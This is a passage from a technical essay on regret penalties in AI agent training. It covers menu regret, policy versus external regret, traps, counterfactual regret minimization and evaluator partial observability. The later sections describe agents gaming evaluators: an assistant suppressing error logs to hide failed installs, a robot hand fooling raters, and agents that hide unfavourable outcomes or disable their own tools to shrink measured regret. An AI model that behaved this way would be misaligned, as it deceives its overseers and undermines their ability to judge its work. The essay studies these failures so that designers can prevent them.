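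If the two weights are equal, the effective weight is λ/(1+λ), which is always below 1, so no penalty can make the agent prefer the sure 5. In the restaurant example the threshold is only 0.5, so the agent prefers the chicken-only restaurant to the one with both dishes once λ exceeds 1. It prefers the beef-only restaurant to the one with both dishes at any λ above zero.

The incentive survives because Sarver's formula charges twice for the same mistake. A person who goes to the restaurant with both dishes and orders the wrong one pays for the shortfall as regret about her dish, and again as part of her regret about the whole evening. The alternative is to divide the shortfall into two parts. One part is the gap between the best item anywhere and the best item on the chosen menu, and the other is the gap between the best item on that menu and the item she picked. With weights $K_0$ and $K_1$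 on these parts, the same algebra gives an effective weight of

$$K = \frac{K_1-K_0}{1+K_0}$$

With equal weights, the value of the best item on the chosen menu now cancels out of the sum, as the intermediate values did for ex-ante regret. This leaves a comparison with everything that was available at the start. In the door example, the narrow door scores 5 − 5λ and the wide door scores 8 − 2λ, so the wide door always scores higher.

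Putting too much weight on the menu causes the opposite problem. Suppose $K_0 = 3$, $K_1 = 0$, and the narrow door leads to a sure 8.5. That is 1.5 less than the best box, so the narrow door scores $8.5 - 3 \times 1.5 = 4$. The wide door scores 8, because it keeps the best box on the menu and so incurs no penalty even if the agent opens the wrong box. The agent would therefore choose the wide door, giving up half a unit of expected reward to keep an option it doesn't know how to find.

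The objection therefore holds for some regret penalties but not others, and regret theory does not settle which penalty a designer should use. *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems* (2015) notes that it is unclear which menu to use in computing regret when an agent makes a series of decisions. One earlier approach includes only the plans that the agent could carry out, given how it will behave later. Under that rule, an agent could shrink the menu by making itself unable to carry out a plan.

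The paper also suggests that opportunities the agent gave up recently might count for more than older ones. If the evaluator counts only a fifth of the shortfall from an option the agent has given up, the narrow door's regret falls from 5 to 1, and the narrow door again scores higher once λ exceeds 3. If the weight keeps falling with time, the agent does better by discarding options early.

### A default that escapes regret

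An agent that can't change its menu can still avoid the regret penalty if one of the actions on the menu is exempt from it. *Choice overload and asymmetric regret* (Buturak and Evren, 2017) models a shopper who evaluates every product as Sarver's diner would, but feels no regret about buying nothing, which is the default and has a fixed value.

In their example, a shop sells rose jam and hibiscus jam. The shopper is equally likely to prefer either, and she will value the jam she prefers at 5 and the other at 1. Her K is 2, and buying nothing is worth 0. If the shop stocks only one jam, she expects a value of 3 and buys it. If it stocks both, she has an even chance of picking the wrong one and falling short by 4, which carries a regret penalty of 2 × 4 = 8. Her average penalty is 4, so either jam is now worth 3 − 4 = −1, and she buys nothing.

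Buturak and Evren prove that some menu will have this effect whenever K is above zero and the shopper is uncertain about her tastes. If K alone increases, every menu that already drives her to the default still does, and other menus may start to. She still ranks the products against each other by expected value, as in Sarver's model.

In the corresponding case for the two doors, the agent is already in the room with the two boxes and can also leave and collect 5. If the evaluator exempts leaving from regret, the agent leaves once λ exceeds 1.5. If the evaluator also applies regret to leaving, by comparing it with the boxes, leaving scores 5 − 5λ and the agent never leaves. If a designer exempted an action that seems safe, such as handing a task back to a person, the agent would have a reason to hand back tasks with many plausible approaches, even those it could expect to do well.

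Some evidence suggests that people behave like the shopper. Buturak and Evren cite a field study by Iyengar and Lepper, in which a small tasting booth in a grocery shop produced far more sales than a larger one, and a laboratory experiment by Dean, in which larger choice sets made subjects more likely to keep the default. Neither result shows that regret was the cause. Buturak and Evren give another explanation for cases where the default is to put off the decision. Someone who keeps an old television for a while may learn what she wants before buying a new one, and a longer menu makes that knowledge more valuable. If K stands for the importance of later consumption instead of the strength of regret, the condition for waiting is algebraically the same as the condition for choosing the default. An agent that often defers may likewise be avoiding regret or sensibly waiting for information.

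### Searching through many options

So far the agent has paid nothing to examine its options. Irons and Hepburn (2007), in *Regret theory and the tyranny of choice*, put Loomes and Sugden's theory into three models of search. They find that beyond a threshold number of options, people who experience regret become worse off as the number grows. (Whether they regret options that they never examined is a separate matter, since some kinds of regret depend on what a person finds out.)

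Auster and Che (2025), in *Pandora's Box Reopened*, reach a similar result for a searcher who does not know the probabilities. Each box costs something to open and contains either a prize or nothing. The searcher minimizes her worst-case regret, measured against someone who knows where the prizes are. Auster and Che prove that her worst case has at most one prize, hidden where she is least likely to look. They also prove that adding boxes makes her less willing to start searching, provided the new boxes cost at least as much to open as the cheapest existing one.

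Suppose the prize is worth 10 and each box costs 1 to open. A searcher who never starts has a regret of at most 9, the prize minus the cost of opening the right box. If exactly one of 20 boxes holds the prize, finding it by opening boxes in random order takes 10.5 openings on average, which costs more than the prize is worth. No search plan can guarantee a regret below 9, so she opens nothing, even though the prize is certain to be there in her worst case. An agent that maximized expected reward and knew that each box independently had an even chance of holding a prize would start at once and could ignore any boxes it did not need.

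This searcher cannot influence her comparator, because the prizes she is compared with are the same whether or not she looks. She is reluctant to search because she judges each plan by its worst case. Auster and Che point out that when the probabilities are fixed, minimizing expected regret is equivalent to maximizing expected payoff. A regret penalty averaged over a fixed set of training situations would therefore not discourage search in this way, but training against an adversary that picks the situations with the most regret could.

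They suggest guiding the search instead of cutting the number of options. If the searcher had a reliable hint that only five of the 20 boxes could hold the prize, she could limit her regret to 5 by opening those boxes until she found it, and staying out would no longer be her best plan.

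## Staying out of situations where regret is counted

In Sarver's model, a person picks one menu and then one item from it. In a longer task, each action affects which states the agent visits next and how other agents respond. The evaluator may add up regret only over the states the agent visits, or may compare the agent with alternatives while holding fixed the history that its own actions produced. In either case, an agent that has ruined its prospects can appear to have no regret.

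### External regret and policy regret

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, examined this problem in repeated games, where an agent acts round after round against another player or a changing environment. Let $u_t(a_1,\dots,a_t)$ be the agent's reward in round $t$. It can depend on all the agent's actions so far, because the other side may react to them. External regret, the shortfall from the best single action, keeps the other side's moves as they were:

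$$\max_a \sum_t u_t(a_1,\dots,a_{t-1},a) \;-\; \sum_t u_t(a_1,\dots,a_t)$$

Policy regret also uses the best single action, but lets the other side react to it:

$$\max_a \sum_t u_t(a,\dots,a) \;-\; \sum_t u_t(a_1,\dots,a_t)$$

Only the first formula's comparator includes the agent's past actions. If the other side does not react to what the agent does, as the weather does not react to a forecast, the two formulas are equal.

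They can differ greatly in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Both get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Suppose the agent plays 100 rounds against tit-for-tat, a strategy that cooperates in the first round and then copies the agent's previous move. In *How to Combine Expert (or Novice) Advice when Actions Impact the Environment*, De Farias and Megiddo (2003) used this game and opponent to criticize learning methods that minimize regret.

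An agent that always defects gets 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other 99, for a total of 104. Its opponent cooperated once and then defected 99 times. Against those same moves, always cooperating would have earned 3, so the agent's external regret is 0. But if the agent had always cooperated, the opponent would have too, and the agent would have earned 300, so its policy regret is 196.

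| Plan over 100 rounds | Return | External regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 104 | 0 | 196 |
| Always cooperate | 300 | 200 | 0 |
| Cooperate until the last round, then defect | 302 | 198 | −2 |
| Alternate, starting and ending with defection | 251 | 49 | 49 |

The always-cooperating agent has a large external regret because defecting looks much better against its opponent's 100 cooperative moves. If the designer penalizes external regret, always defecting scores higher than always cooperating once λ exceeds 0.98. A perfect planner can find better compromises, such as alternating, which scores 251 − 49λ, but once λ exceeds 3, no plan scores higher than always defecting. The agent then gives up almost two thirds of the attainable return to keep its opponent defecting, so that cooperating would not have scored higher in hindsight.

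Arora and his co-authors point out that an algorithm can obtain a small regret either by doing well or by lowering the comparator. They describe one that repeats an action to which the other side always responds with the worst possible losses, whatever the algorithm does next. Its regret stops growing, but it is "merely learning how to make its competitors look bad". Swap regret has the same weakness, because it also keeps the other side's moves fixed.

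Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018) prove in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* that in some settings any sequence of actions with low external regret must have high policy regret, and vice versa. Playing against a tit-for-tat opponent is one such setting. Every cooperative move adds at least 1 to external regret, so an agent with low external regret rarely cooperates and therefore rarely earns more than 1 a round.

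### When the two measures agree

A penalty on policy regret does not create this incentive. The best single action against tit-for-tat earns 300 whatever the agent does, so the plan with the highest return is still best. But to compute policy regret, the evaluator has to know how the opponent would have reacted to actions the agent did not take, and the record of play may not show this.

A designer who controls the other side can instead make it unresponsive to the agent. *Mechanisms for a No-Regret Agent* (Camara, Hartline and Johnsen, 2020) does this in a model where a drug company designs trials to persuade a regulator. The company commits in advance to a rule that depends on how good past drugs turned out to be but not on the regulator's past decisions. The regulator's decisions then cannot affect its future opportunities, so its external regret and policy regret are equal. In training,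 the equivalent would be a sequence of tasks that does not depend on how the agent handled earlier ones.

If the opponent does respond but soon forgets, the designer can have the agent repeat each action for several rounds and treat the batch as one choice. Against tit-for-tat with batches of ten rounds, defecting throughout a batch earns 14 if the agent cooperated in the previous batch and 10 if it defected. Cooperating throughout earns 30 and 27 in the same two cases. Cooperation is better in both cases because the opponent has nine rounds to respond to it. When regret is computed over batches, always defecting has an external regret of 169, which is most of the true 196.

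Arora, Dekel and Tewari prove that batching works against any opponent whose memory covers a fixed number of past rounds, but it slows learning. For a standard algorithm whose regret grows with the square root of the number of rounds, the bound on policy regret with batching grows with the two-thirds power. De Farias and Megiddo's similar algorithm follows each strategy for longer and longer stretches and judges it only by the rewards it actually earned. It can learn to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma.

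Arora, Dinitz and their co-authors also find that the two measures do not conflict if both players use learning algorithms that keep external regret low and respond little to changes in the last few moves. But in the prisoner's dilemma, two such learners still end up defecting almost all the time. Each has little policy regret because the other would barely react to a few rounds of cooperation.

### Traps

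Batches of any length fail if the opponent remembers every earlier round. In the proof that no algorithm can guarantee low policy regret against every opponent, the agent's first action fixes its losses in all later rounds. Every action is equally good from the second round on, so external regret is 0. Policy regret, however, can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

A *trap* is a state from which the agent can no longer reach good outcomes. Suppose the opponent in the prisoner's dilemma, instead of playing tit-for-tat, cooperates until the agent first defects and then defects forever. Always defecting still earns 104 and the best plan still earns 302, so the total ex-ante regret is 198 against either opponent, but its timing is very different. Against tit-for-tat, the first defection has a regret of only 1, because the agent could still restore cooperation, and each further defection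 has a regret of 2 until near the end. Against the unforgiving opponent, the first defection has a regret of 198 and every later one has a regret of 0.

An evaluator that starts counting regret in the second round therefore finds nothing wrong with the agent's play against the unforgiving opponent. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) remark that an agent in a trap "is (finally) acting optimally". They study agents that are guaranteed to approach the best performance possible from wherever they are. In any environment where near-maximal reward forever is out of reach, such an agent eventually gets itself destroyed or loses the ability to do so, with probability 1, because the guarantee requires it to keep trying everything. These agents explore recklessly and have no motive to enter traps, but once one is trapped,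 its performance is compared only with the best it can still achieve from there.

A regret-penalized agent can also have the motive. Suppose a robot has 100 days of delicate work. A flawless day is worth 10, and the robot loses 1 a day through mistakes. If it breaks its only fine tool before starting, it can only sweep floors, which is worth 4 a day and which it does perfectly. Working scores 900 − 100λ. If the evaluator counts regret only from the first working day onward, breaking the tool scores 400, so the robot prefers to break it when λ exceeds 5.

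Penalizing the act of breaking the tool, which has a regret of 600, would correct the incentive, but only if the penalty applies to the full 600 at once. If the designer caps the penalized regret of any single step at 10 to keep training stable, breaking the tool scores 400 − 10λ and becomes the better choice again once λ exceeds about 5.6. Averaging regret over time has a similar effect, because with discounting, the loss from entering a trap has a fixed size, and its share of the average shrinks toward zero as the agent spends more time there.

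Researchers use measures that leave out losses from traps because an agent may have no way to tell which action is the trap. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, illustrate this with a "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent can't know which is which. Suppose the rewards are 1 and 0 per round. An agent that picks the first action with probability $p$ loses, on average, a share $1-p$ of the total reward if that action leads to heaven and a share $p$ if it leads to hell. The larger of these shares is always at least half. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses a similar example to show that, whatever the agent does, regret measured from the start must grow in proportion to time in at least one of two environments.

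Theorists therefore usually assume that the agent can recover from every mistake or that it is reset from time to time. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that most methods with performance guarantees assume either that no mistake is fatal or that many fatal mistakes during training are acceptable. The other common approach is to compare the agent with a reference policy only in the states the agent visits. Plaut and colleagues object that this standard counts an agent as successful even if it gets trapped where rewards are permanently low.

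Their own solution gives the agent a mentor it can ask for help. They define regret as the mentor's expected total reward minus the agent's, when both start in the same state and then follow their own paths. An agent that breaks its tool is thus compared with a mentor who still has one. The agent asks for help in unfamiliar situations. Its average regret and its rate of asking both go to zero under certain assumptions, including that what it learns in one state carries over to similar states. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) obtains low regret without a mentor by making the agent cautious, in a model where individual actions can cause irreparable harm.

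### Charging for states the agent does not visit

Counterfactual regret minimization handles the problem differently. Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues (2007), in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*, developed it for games such as poker. The method assigns a regret to each *information set*, a group of situations that the player cannot tell apart. For a single play of the game, the regret at information set $I$ is

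$$R(I) = \max_a \; \pi_{-i}(I)\,\big[u(\sigma_{I\to a}, I) - u(\sigma, I)\big]$$

Here $\sigma$ stands for the strategies of all the players, and $u(\sigma,I)$ is the agent's expected value once play reaches $I$. The strategy $\sigma_{I\to a}$ is the same except that the agent takes action $a$ at $I$. The weight $\pi_{-i}(I)$ is the probability that chance and the other players lead to $I$, with the agent's own contribution set to 1, as if it had played to reach $I$. Over many plays, the method averages the weighted differences for each action before taking the maximum.

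In the two-door example, the room behind the wide door is one information set because the agent can't tell which box holds 10. Only the agent's own choice of door can keep it out of the room, so the room's weight is 1. An evaluator that multiplies the room's hindsight regret by this weight counts a regret of 2 whether or not the agent enters. The narrow door then scores 5 − 2λ and the wide door 8 − 2λ, so the wide door is better at every λ. If a coin toss locked the wide door half the time, the weight would be one half and the evaluator would count a regret of 1, again whatever the agent did.

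The full method would remove even this penalty in the long run, because it compares the agent with the best single choice over many plays, and neither box does much better than the other overall if somebody shuffles them each time. If the regret penalty is instead calculated separately for each visit, it stays at 2, but it can still use the full method's weight.

Zinkevich and colleagues prove that the local regrets limit the agent's overall regret, which is what it could have gained by replacing its whole strategy while the other players kept theirs:

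$$\text{overall regret} \;\le\; \sum_I \max\big(R(I),\,0\big)$$

The theorem closes a gap in the earlier evaluator, which valued the wide door by what the agent would do behind it. Under that evaluator, with labelled boxes, an agent that took the narrow door but would have picked the 6 behind the wide one had a regret of only 1. The counterfactual method adds a regret of 4 for the unused plan to pick the 6, which brings the total to the true shortfall of 5. If the agent had planned to pick the 10, its regret would be 5 at the doors and 0 in the room, so it gains nothing by planning to pick the worse box.

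The method also catches the agent that always defects against tit-for-tat, provided the evaluator treats all 100 rounds as one game. The opponent's strategy stays fixed, but its moves still depend on the agent's because the strategy is to copy them. At the start, cooperating once and then defecting would earn 106 instead of 104, a regret of 2. If the agent had cooperated in the first round, cooperating again in the second would gain another 2. Along this path, which the agent never took, the same gain is available in each of the first 99 rounds, and these gains add up to the full 198 by which the agent falls short of the best plan. If the opponent changed its strategy for the next match because of how the agent played this one, the problem of external regret would return at the level of matches.

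The player can reduce each of these local regrets by changing only what it does at that information set. Zinkevich and his co-authors have the player choose each action with probability proportional to its accumulated positive regret, and prove that the player's average overall regret then shrinks with the inverse square root of the number of plays. After two billion iterations on a simplified form of two-player poker, the strategy would lose at most 2.2 thousandths of a small bet per hand to the best opponent within the simplified game, compared with 750 thousandths for a player who always folds. The method adjusts each decision separately and does not train an agent to maximize reward minus a penalty, so its success does not show how a regret-penalized agent would behave under the same weighting.

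### What the remedy costs

The evaluator can penalize regret in states the agent doesn't visit only if it knows what would have happened there. This is possible in poker, where the rules supply a complete model of the game. Elsewhere, a causal model may be wrong about those states, and the agent's experience will not correct it.

*The Advantage Regret-Matching Actor-Critic* (Gruslys, Lanctot and colleagues, 2020) discusses ways to do without a complete model. One of them, importance sampling, uses only recorded play and weights each visit in inverse proportion to the agent's probability of making it. If the agent enters the wide room once in 100 attempts, the estimated charge is 0 in 99 attempts and averages 200 in the other. This gives the correct average of 2, but individual estimates are very unreliable. In long tasks, the estimates can vary enormously because the agent's probabilities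 multiply over many steps.

If the agent never enters the room, there are no visits to count, so the estimated charge is 0. The narrow door then scores 5 and the wide door scores 8 − 2λ, so the agent again prefers the narrow door once λ exceeds 1.5. The remedy therefore needs either data from another source or a rule that makes the agent occasionally visit every relevant state, which is dangerous if some of those states are traps.

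Gruslys and colleagues instead train a network to estimate the values from play by a mixture of past strategies, with some added exploration. This avoids the extreme weights but introduces bias, because in a large game the network has to generalize to situations it has not seen. Jin, Keutzer and Levine (2017), in *Regret Minimization for Partially Observable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, adapt the method to a single agent and fit their estimates to batches of play by its current policy. They report substantial improvements over strong existing methods in navigation tasks in the video games Doom and Minecraft. But a batch contains no new evidence about places the current policy avoids, so such an estimate gives a designer little protection against an agent that stays away from those places.

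The other drawback is that the sum of local regrets is only an upper bound, which can be far too high. In the prisoner's dilemma, the 99 points on the cooperative path contribute exactly 198 to this sum. But the agent could have played any mixture of moves before each round, and each possible history is a separate information set with a weight of 1. The local regrets of always defecting, added over all these information sets, come to about $1.6 \times 10^{30}$. *Hindsight Rational Learning for Sequential Decision-Making* (Morrill, 2022) extends the method to tasks that continue indefinitely, where listing every history would be impossible.

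An excessive regret penalty does no harm if it is the same for every policy, but it can distort behaviour if the agent can reduce it by giving up something useful. Suppose one door leads to a sure reward of 12, and twenty others each lead to a room with two labelled boxes, holding 10 and 6. The agent would misread the labels a quarter of the time, so each room has a local regret of 1. It correctly takes the 12 and has no overall regret, yet the local regrets add up to 20. If it could give up 1 unit of reward to learn to read the labels perfectly, this would raise its score whenever λ exceeded 0.05, even though it would never open a box. Penalizing overall regret instead would avoid this problem, but the evaluator would then have to find the best complete strategy, which local regrets were meant to make unnecessary.

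## Avoiding the sight of better alternatives

An evaluator that can't reliably predict what would have happened may restrict the penalty to alternatives whose outcomes somebody has observed. Measured regret then depends on which outcomes are observed, so an agent that can keep anyone from observing a better outcome can lower its comparator without giving up any options.

### The cost of an opened box

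Suppose the agent is in the room with the two boxes, and the evaluator counts the unchosen box only if someone opens it. An agent that finds 6 can infer that the other box held 10, but that inference doesn't count. Let *p* be the probability that someone opens the other box afterwards. Regret averages 2 if someone does and counts as 0 otherwise, so the expected penalty is 2λp. The agent would give up to 2λp of reward to keep the box shut, although opening it doesn't change what the agent receives.

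The rule also affects which tasks the agent prefers. Suppose an inspector always opens both boxes in this room after the agent chooses. A second room has boxes holding 9 and 5, and nobody opens the unchosen one. The first room scores 8 − 2λ and the second scores 7. Once λ exceeds 0.5, the agent prefers the second room, even though its boxes are worse.

In Sarver's model, a proportional penalty does not distort choices from a fixed set of options, but it can under partial observation if the agent's choice determines what the evaluator sees. Suppose the agent can take a sure 7 or open a box that holds 10 or 6 with equal chances. The box falls 1 short of the sure 7 half the time, so it scores 8 − 0.5λ. If an inspector opens the box whatever the agent chooses, the sure 7 falls 3 short half the time and scores 7 − 1.5λ, which is worse at every λ. But if the box stays shut unless the agent chooses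 it, the sure 7 incurs no penalty, and the agent prefers it once λ exceeds 2.

### Finding out before and after choosing

Whether the agent wants to know which box holds 10 depends on when it would find out:

| When the contents come to light | Expected reward | Average regret | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Before the choice | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| After the choice | 8 | 2 | 8 − 2λ |

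Compared with never learning the boxes' contents, learning them after choosing is worth −2λ to the agent, and learning them before choosing is worth 2. If an inspector would otherwise open both boxes after the choice, learning the contents beforehand is worth 2 + 2λ, because it raises the reward by 2 and avoids the penalty of 2λ.

The same pattern holds for any evidence. Let $u_i$ be the value of option $i$ and $X$ the evidence. Given $X$, the best option has an expected value at least as high as that of any particular option $j$. Averaging over everything the evidence might show gives

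$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_i \mathbb{E}[u_i \mid X]\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{E}[u_j \mid X]\big] = \mathbb{E}[u_j]$$

Since this is true of every $j$, it is true of the option that looked best in advance:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_i \mathbb{E}[u_i \mid X]\big] \;\ge\; \max_j \mathbb{E}[u_j]$$

The difference between the two sides, $G$, is what decision theorists call the value of information, the average gain to someone who can still act on the evidence. If the evidence arrives too late, the agent's reward stays the same while the comparator rises by $G$ on average, so the agent's average penalty rises by λG. For the two boxes, $G$ is 2. $G$ is zero only if the option that looked best in advance stays best whatever the evidence shows, so the agent has no reason to avoid news that could not have changed its choice.

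Yang and colleagues' proposed regret for robots has this form because it depends on what the recorded attempt reveals. By the inequality, a robot whose attempts reveal little about friction or mass will have lower average regret than an equally competent robot whose attempts reveal a lot.

Evidence is often neither fully usable nor useless. Suppose the agent has to pick a box while both are closed, and someone may then open both while the agent can still swap, at a cost of *c*. If it picked the 6 and *c* is below 4, it swaps, receives 10 − c, and has a regret of *c*. Compared with keeping the first box and never seeing the other, the evidence is worth

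$$2 - \frac{(1+\lambda)\,c}{2}$$

Without a penalty, the agent would want to see the evidence whenever swapping costs less than 4, but with λ at 3, it would prefer not to see it once swapping costs more than 1.

A penalty can also make an agent pay too much for information before choosing. Suppose an inspector always opens both boxes after the choice, λ is 3, and the agent can pay 5 to look first. If the evaluator compares only the contents of the boxes, looking scores 10 − 5 = 5 and guessing scores 8 − 6 = 2. The agent therefore pays 5 for information that is worth 2, and gets 3 less reward on average than it would by guessing. The distortion disappears if the evaluator subtracts the fee from the agent's reward and compares the result with a fixed 10. Looking for a fee of *c* then scores (1 + λ)(2 − c) more than guessing, so the agent pays only when the fee is below 2, as it would without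 a penalty.

### Late evidence that helps the next choice

Evidence that arrives too late for one decision may still improve later ones. Suppose the agent will make 100 visits to the same room, with the 10 in the same box every time, and learns what it has earned only at the end. After the first visit, it gets one chance to have both boxes opened. Opening them would add an average regret penalty of 2λ for the choice it has already made, but would also raise the average reward by 2 on each of the other 99 visits, so the agent would refuse only if λ were above 99.

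The result is different if the chance comes after *k* visits and the evaluator applies the discovery to all of them. Opening the boxes is then worth

$$2(100-k) - 2\lambda k$$

With λ at 1, the agent prefers to stay ignorant once it is more than halfway through. With λ at 3, this happens after 25 visits, when the discovery could still improve 75 choices. The longer an agent has worked on an untested assumption, the more it can lose from a test and the fewer decisions the result can improve. A designer can avoid this by testing assumptions early or by not using late discoveries to judge earlier choices.

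### Penalties that don't depend on what comes to light

An evaluator can remove the motive for hiding outcomes by charging for the shortfall it should expect, whether or not anyone has seen the alternative. In the two-box room, this means comparing the agent's reward with 10 every time. When the evaluator isn't sure what the maximum was, it can use the expected hindsight maximum given the evidence. Evidence then changes individual penalties but not their average, because

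$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{E}[\max_i u_i \mid X]\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\max_i u_i\big]$$

Suppose each of two boxes independently holds 10 or 6 with equal chances, and the agent opens one and finds 6. If the other box stays shut, the evaluator assumes an even chance that it held 10 and counts a regret of 2. If someone opens it, the regret is 4 or 0, which also averages 2, so the agent gains nothing by keeping it shut. However, the evaluator now needs accurate probabilities, and the agent still has a reason to avoid rooms with several uncertain options.

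With random inspection, the evaluator needs to know less. If it opens each unchosen box with probability one quarter and multiplies any regret it finds by four, the average penalty in the two-box room is again 2λ. This works only if the evaluator knows the true probability of inspection. An agent that could secretly halve that probability would halve its expected penalty.

Ex-ante regret avoids the problem with late evidence, since a later discovery can't change what the agent knew when it acted. But if the evaluator penalizes only the choice of box, the agent may avoid *early* evidence instead. For example, the earlier agent that misreads the box labels a quarter of the time scores 9 − λ if it reads them. If it covers them first, it expects 8 from either box and has no ex-ante regret, so it covers them once λ exceeds 1. The evaluator can correct this by also penalizing the decision to cover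 the labels, since covering them lowers the best attainable value from 10 to 8. The agent then scores 8 − 2λ if it covers them, which is always worse than reading them.

### How people respond to expected feedback

Psychologists have tested whether people's choices depend on what they expect to find out afterwards. In *Consequences of regret aversion*, Zeelenberg, Beattie and colleagues (1996) varied the feedback people expected when choosing between gambles. In *Consequences of Regret Aversion-2*, Zeelenberg and Beattie (1997) extended the work to investments and to the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to split a sum and both get nothing if the other refuses. They found that expecting feedback on the option not chosen influenced decisions and could make people take more risks.

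This fits the example of the sure 7, where opening the box whichever option is chosen removes the advantage of playing safe. If regret causes the effect, its direction should depend on which option people expect to hear about. Inman and Zeelenberg found this among consumers, who chose the riskier product more often when they expected feedback on it and less often when they expected feedback on the safer one. The effect was stronger when switching afterwards cost more, as the swapping example suggests.

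The experiment closest to the sealed boxes used lottery tickets. In *Regret aversion and the reluctance to exchange lottery tickets*, Van de Ven and Zeelenberg (2011) offered people a bonus for exchanging their ticket for another, and many refused. More people accepted when their original ticket was in a sealed envelope, so they could not later find out that they had given away the winner. Anticipated regret statistically accounted for the difference. In a second experiment, making people more likely to regret keeping their ticket also led more of them to exchange it.

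In the Dutch Postcode Lottery, a person's postcode is the ticket number, so people who didn't buy a ticket can still learn that they would have won. In the Dutch State Lottery, people get a number only by buying a ticket. *Consequences of regret aversion in real life* (Zeelenberg and Pieters, 2004) compared the two lotteries in four studies. One, with 200 members of a representative panel, found that people anticipated more regret about not playing the Postcode Lottery, but only when they would hear that their neighbours had won. In another, with 200 players of each lottery, anticipated regret influenced decisions to play the Postcode Lottery but not the State Lottery. A further study found no difference between the lotteries in envy or jealousy, which counts against envy of the neighbours as the explanation.

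Araujo, Imas and Wilson (2024), in *Limits on Regret as a Tool for Incentive Design*, tested the effect on 320 students, using 30 draws of a lottery with an expected value of $0.61. Half the students had a fixed ticket and always learned whether it would have won. The others received a ticket only if they entered. The researchers asked for the largest sure payment that each student would turn down in order to play. Some students gave one answer for all 30 draws, and others could revise it before each draw:

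| How students valued the lottery | Result known only to entrants | Result known to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Once, for all 30 draws | 58.5% of expected value | 64.5% |
| Before each draw (first answer) | 92.3% | 81.3% |

When students gave a single answer, revealing the result to everyone raised the average valuation by 6 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. When they could revise their answers, revealing the result lowered the first valuation by 11 points, which was significant. Araujo and colleagues favour the explanation that people who are unsure what a lottery is worth enter partly to learn about it, and have less reason to enter if they will see the results anyway. Learning can't fully explain the results, because their model predicted that being able to revise would not affect valuations of the lottery with public results, but these rose by 17 points.

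Drawing a new random ticket number each round removed the difference between the two lotteries, and a larger online replication found effects close to zero in every comparison. Expected feedback can influence people's choices, but not reliably, and a desire to learn can outweigh the fear of regret. A regret-penalized agent has a similar conflict whenever late evidence would help with later choices, but for the agent, λ and the number of remaining choices determine whether it seeks or avoids that evidence.

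### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

The cases so far assume that the agent and the evaluator learn the same things. If the evaluator has its own view of events, the agent can look into the other box privately and try to hide the result. A related problem arises in RLHF, where people often rate behaviour they have only partly seen. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyses what training rewards in that case.

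In one example, an assistant installs software and the rater sees only a log. The assistant can suppress error messages. If the log doesn't mention a program, the rater may think the assistant never tried to install it, when the installation actually failed. A rater who isn't suspicious enough of missing messages will prefer this log to one that shows an error, so the assistant learns to hide failures. In a second example, successful installations produce no message by default. If the rater is too suspicious of missing messages, the assistant learns to produce a long log that the rater would rather not read.

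Lang and colleagues define two errors, where $G$ now stands for the true return of a sequence of events and $G_{\text{obs}}$ for the return the rater would expect from what they saw:

$$E^+ = \max(0,\; G_{\text{obs}} - G) \qquad E^- = \max(0,\; G - G_{\text{obs}})$$

A policy shows *deceptive inflation* relative to a better policy if it looks better to the rater and has a higher average $E^+$. It shows *overjustification* if it has a lower average $E^-$ but also a lower true return. The paper proves that if any given state always looks the same to the rater, a policy that looks best but isn't must show at least one of these faults relative to a truly optimal policy that doesn't look best.

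A regret penalty can have both faults. Suppose the evaluator doesn't know how the boxes were filled and assumes an average regret of *b* whenever the unchosen box stays shut. If *b* is below 2, the agent gains by keeping the box shut, as the assistant gained by hiding errors. If *b* is above 2, the agent will give up as much as λ(b − 2) of reward to have the box opened, as the other assistant gave up a readable log. The incentive to hide alternatives is strongest when the evaluator counts unseen ones as zero regret, because that is the most generous assumption it can make.

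Setting *b* to 2 makes the agent indifferent only if it must decide before looking in its own box. Otherwise, it can open the other box when it finds 10 in its own and leave it shut when it finds 6. Its regret then counts as 0 half the time and 2 the other half, which averages 1, half the true figure. Lang and colleagues give mathematical examples of the same behaviour, in which a policy learns to hide bad luck and to reveal good luck even when revealing it has a drawback.

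An evaluator who knew about this habit would treat every shut box as evidence that it held 10 and count a regret of 4 each time, which brings the average back to 2. More generally, Lang and colleagues note that an evaluator who knew the agent's exact policy and reasoned perfectly about the environment would make no error on average, even without observing anything. They call this case unrealistic, and it is especially unrealistic during training, because the policy keeps changing.

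A more practical remedy is to account for the rater's limited view when interpreting the ratings. Lang and colleagues tested this with a simulated rater on four variants of their software examples. Standard RLHF failed on all four, while the corrected method found the best policy in three, though they attribute one of these successes to luck. However, different goals can lead to exactly the same ratings. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, start from a known case in which a simulated robot hand hovered in front of a ball and raters thought it had grasped the ball. A designer who knows what the raters believed can correctly infer from their approval that they value grasping. They show that the ambiguity about the raters' goals disappears if the raters' beliefs, across everything they observe, vary in enough ways to separate the features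 they care about. To use this approach with a regret penalty, a designer would also have to model what the evaluator believes about the alternatives.

Other remedies give the evaluator more information. *RLHS* (2025) has people give feedback after seeing a simulation of how an AI system's advice turns out, because they often mispredict how it will turn out for them. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* that training on final outcomes rewarded language-model agents for conduct the rater could not see. Penalties from a monitor that read the full record and kept learning alongside the agent greatly reduced this conduct. A full record shows everything the agent did, including any attempt to hide an outcome, but it usually doesn't show what the other actions would have achieved. The evaluator still needs a causal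 model to estimate that for a regret penalty.

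## Vague causal models and errors in the comparison

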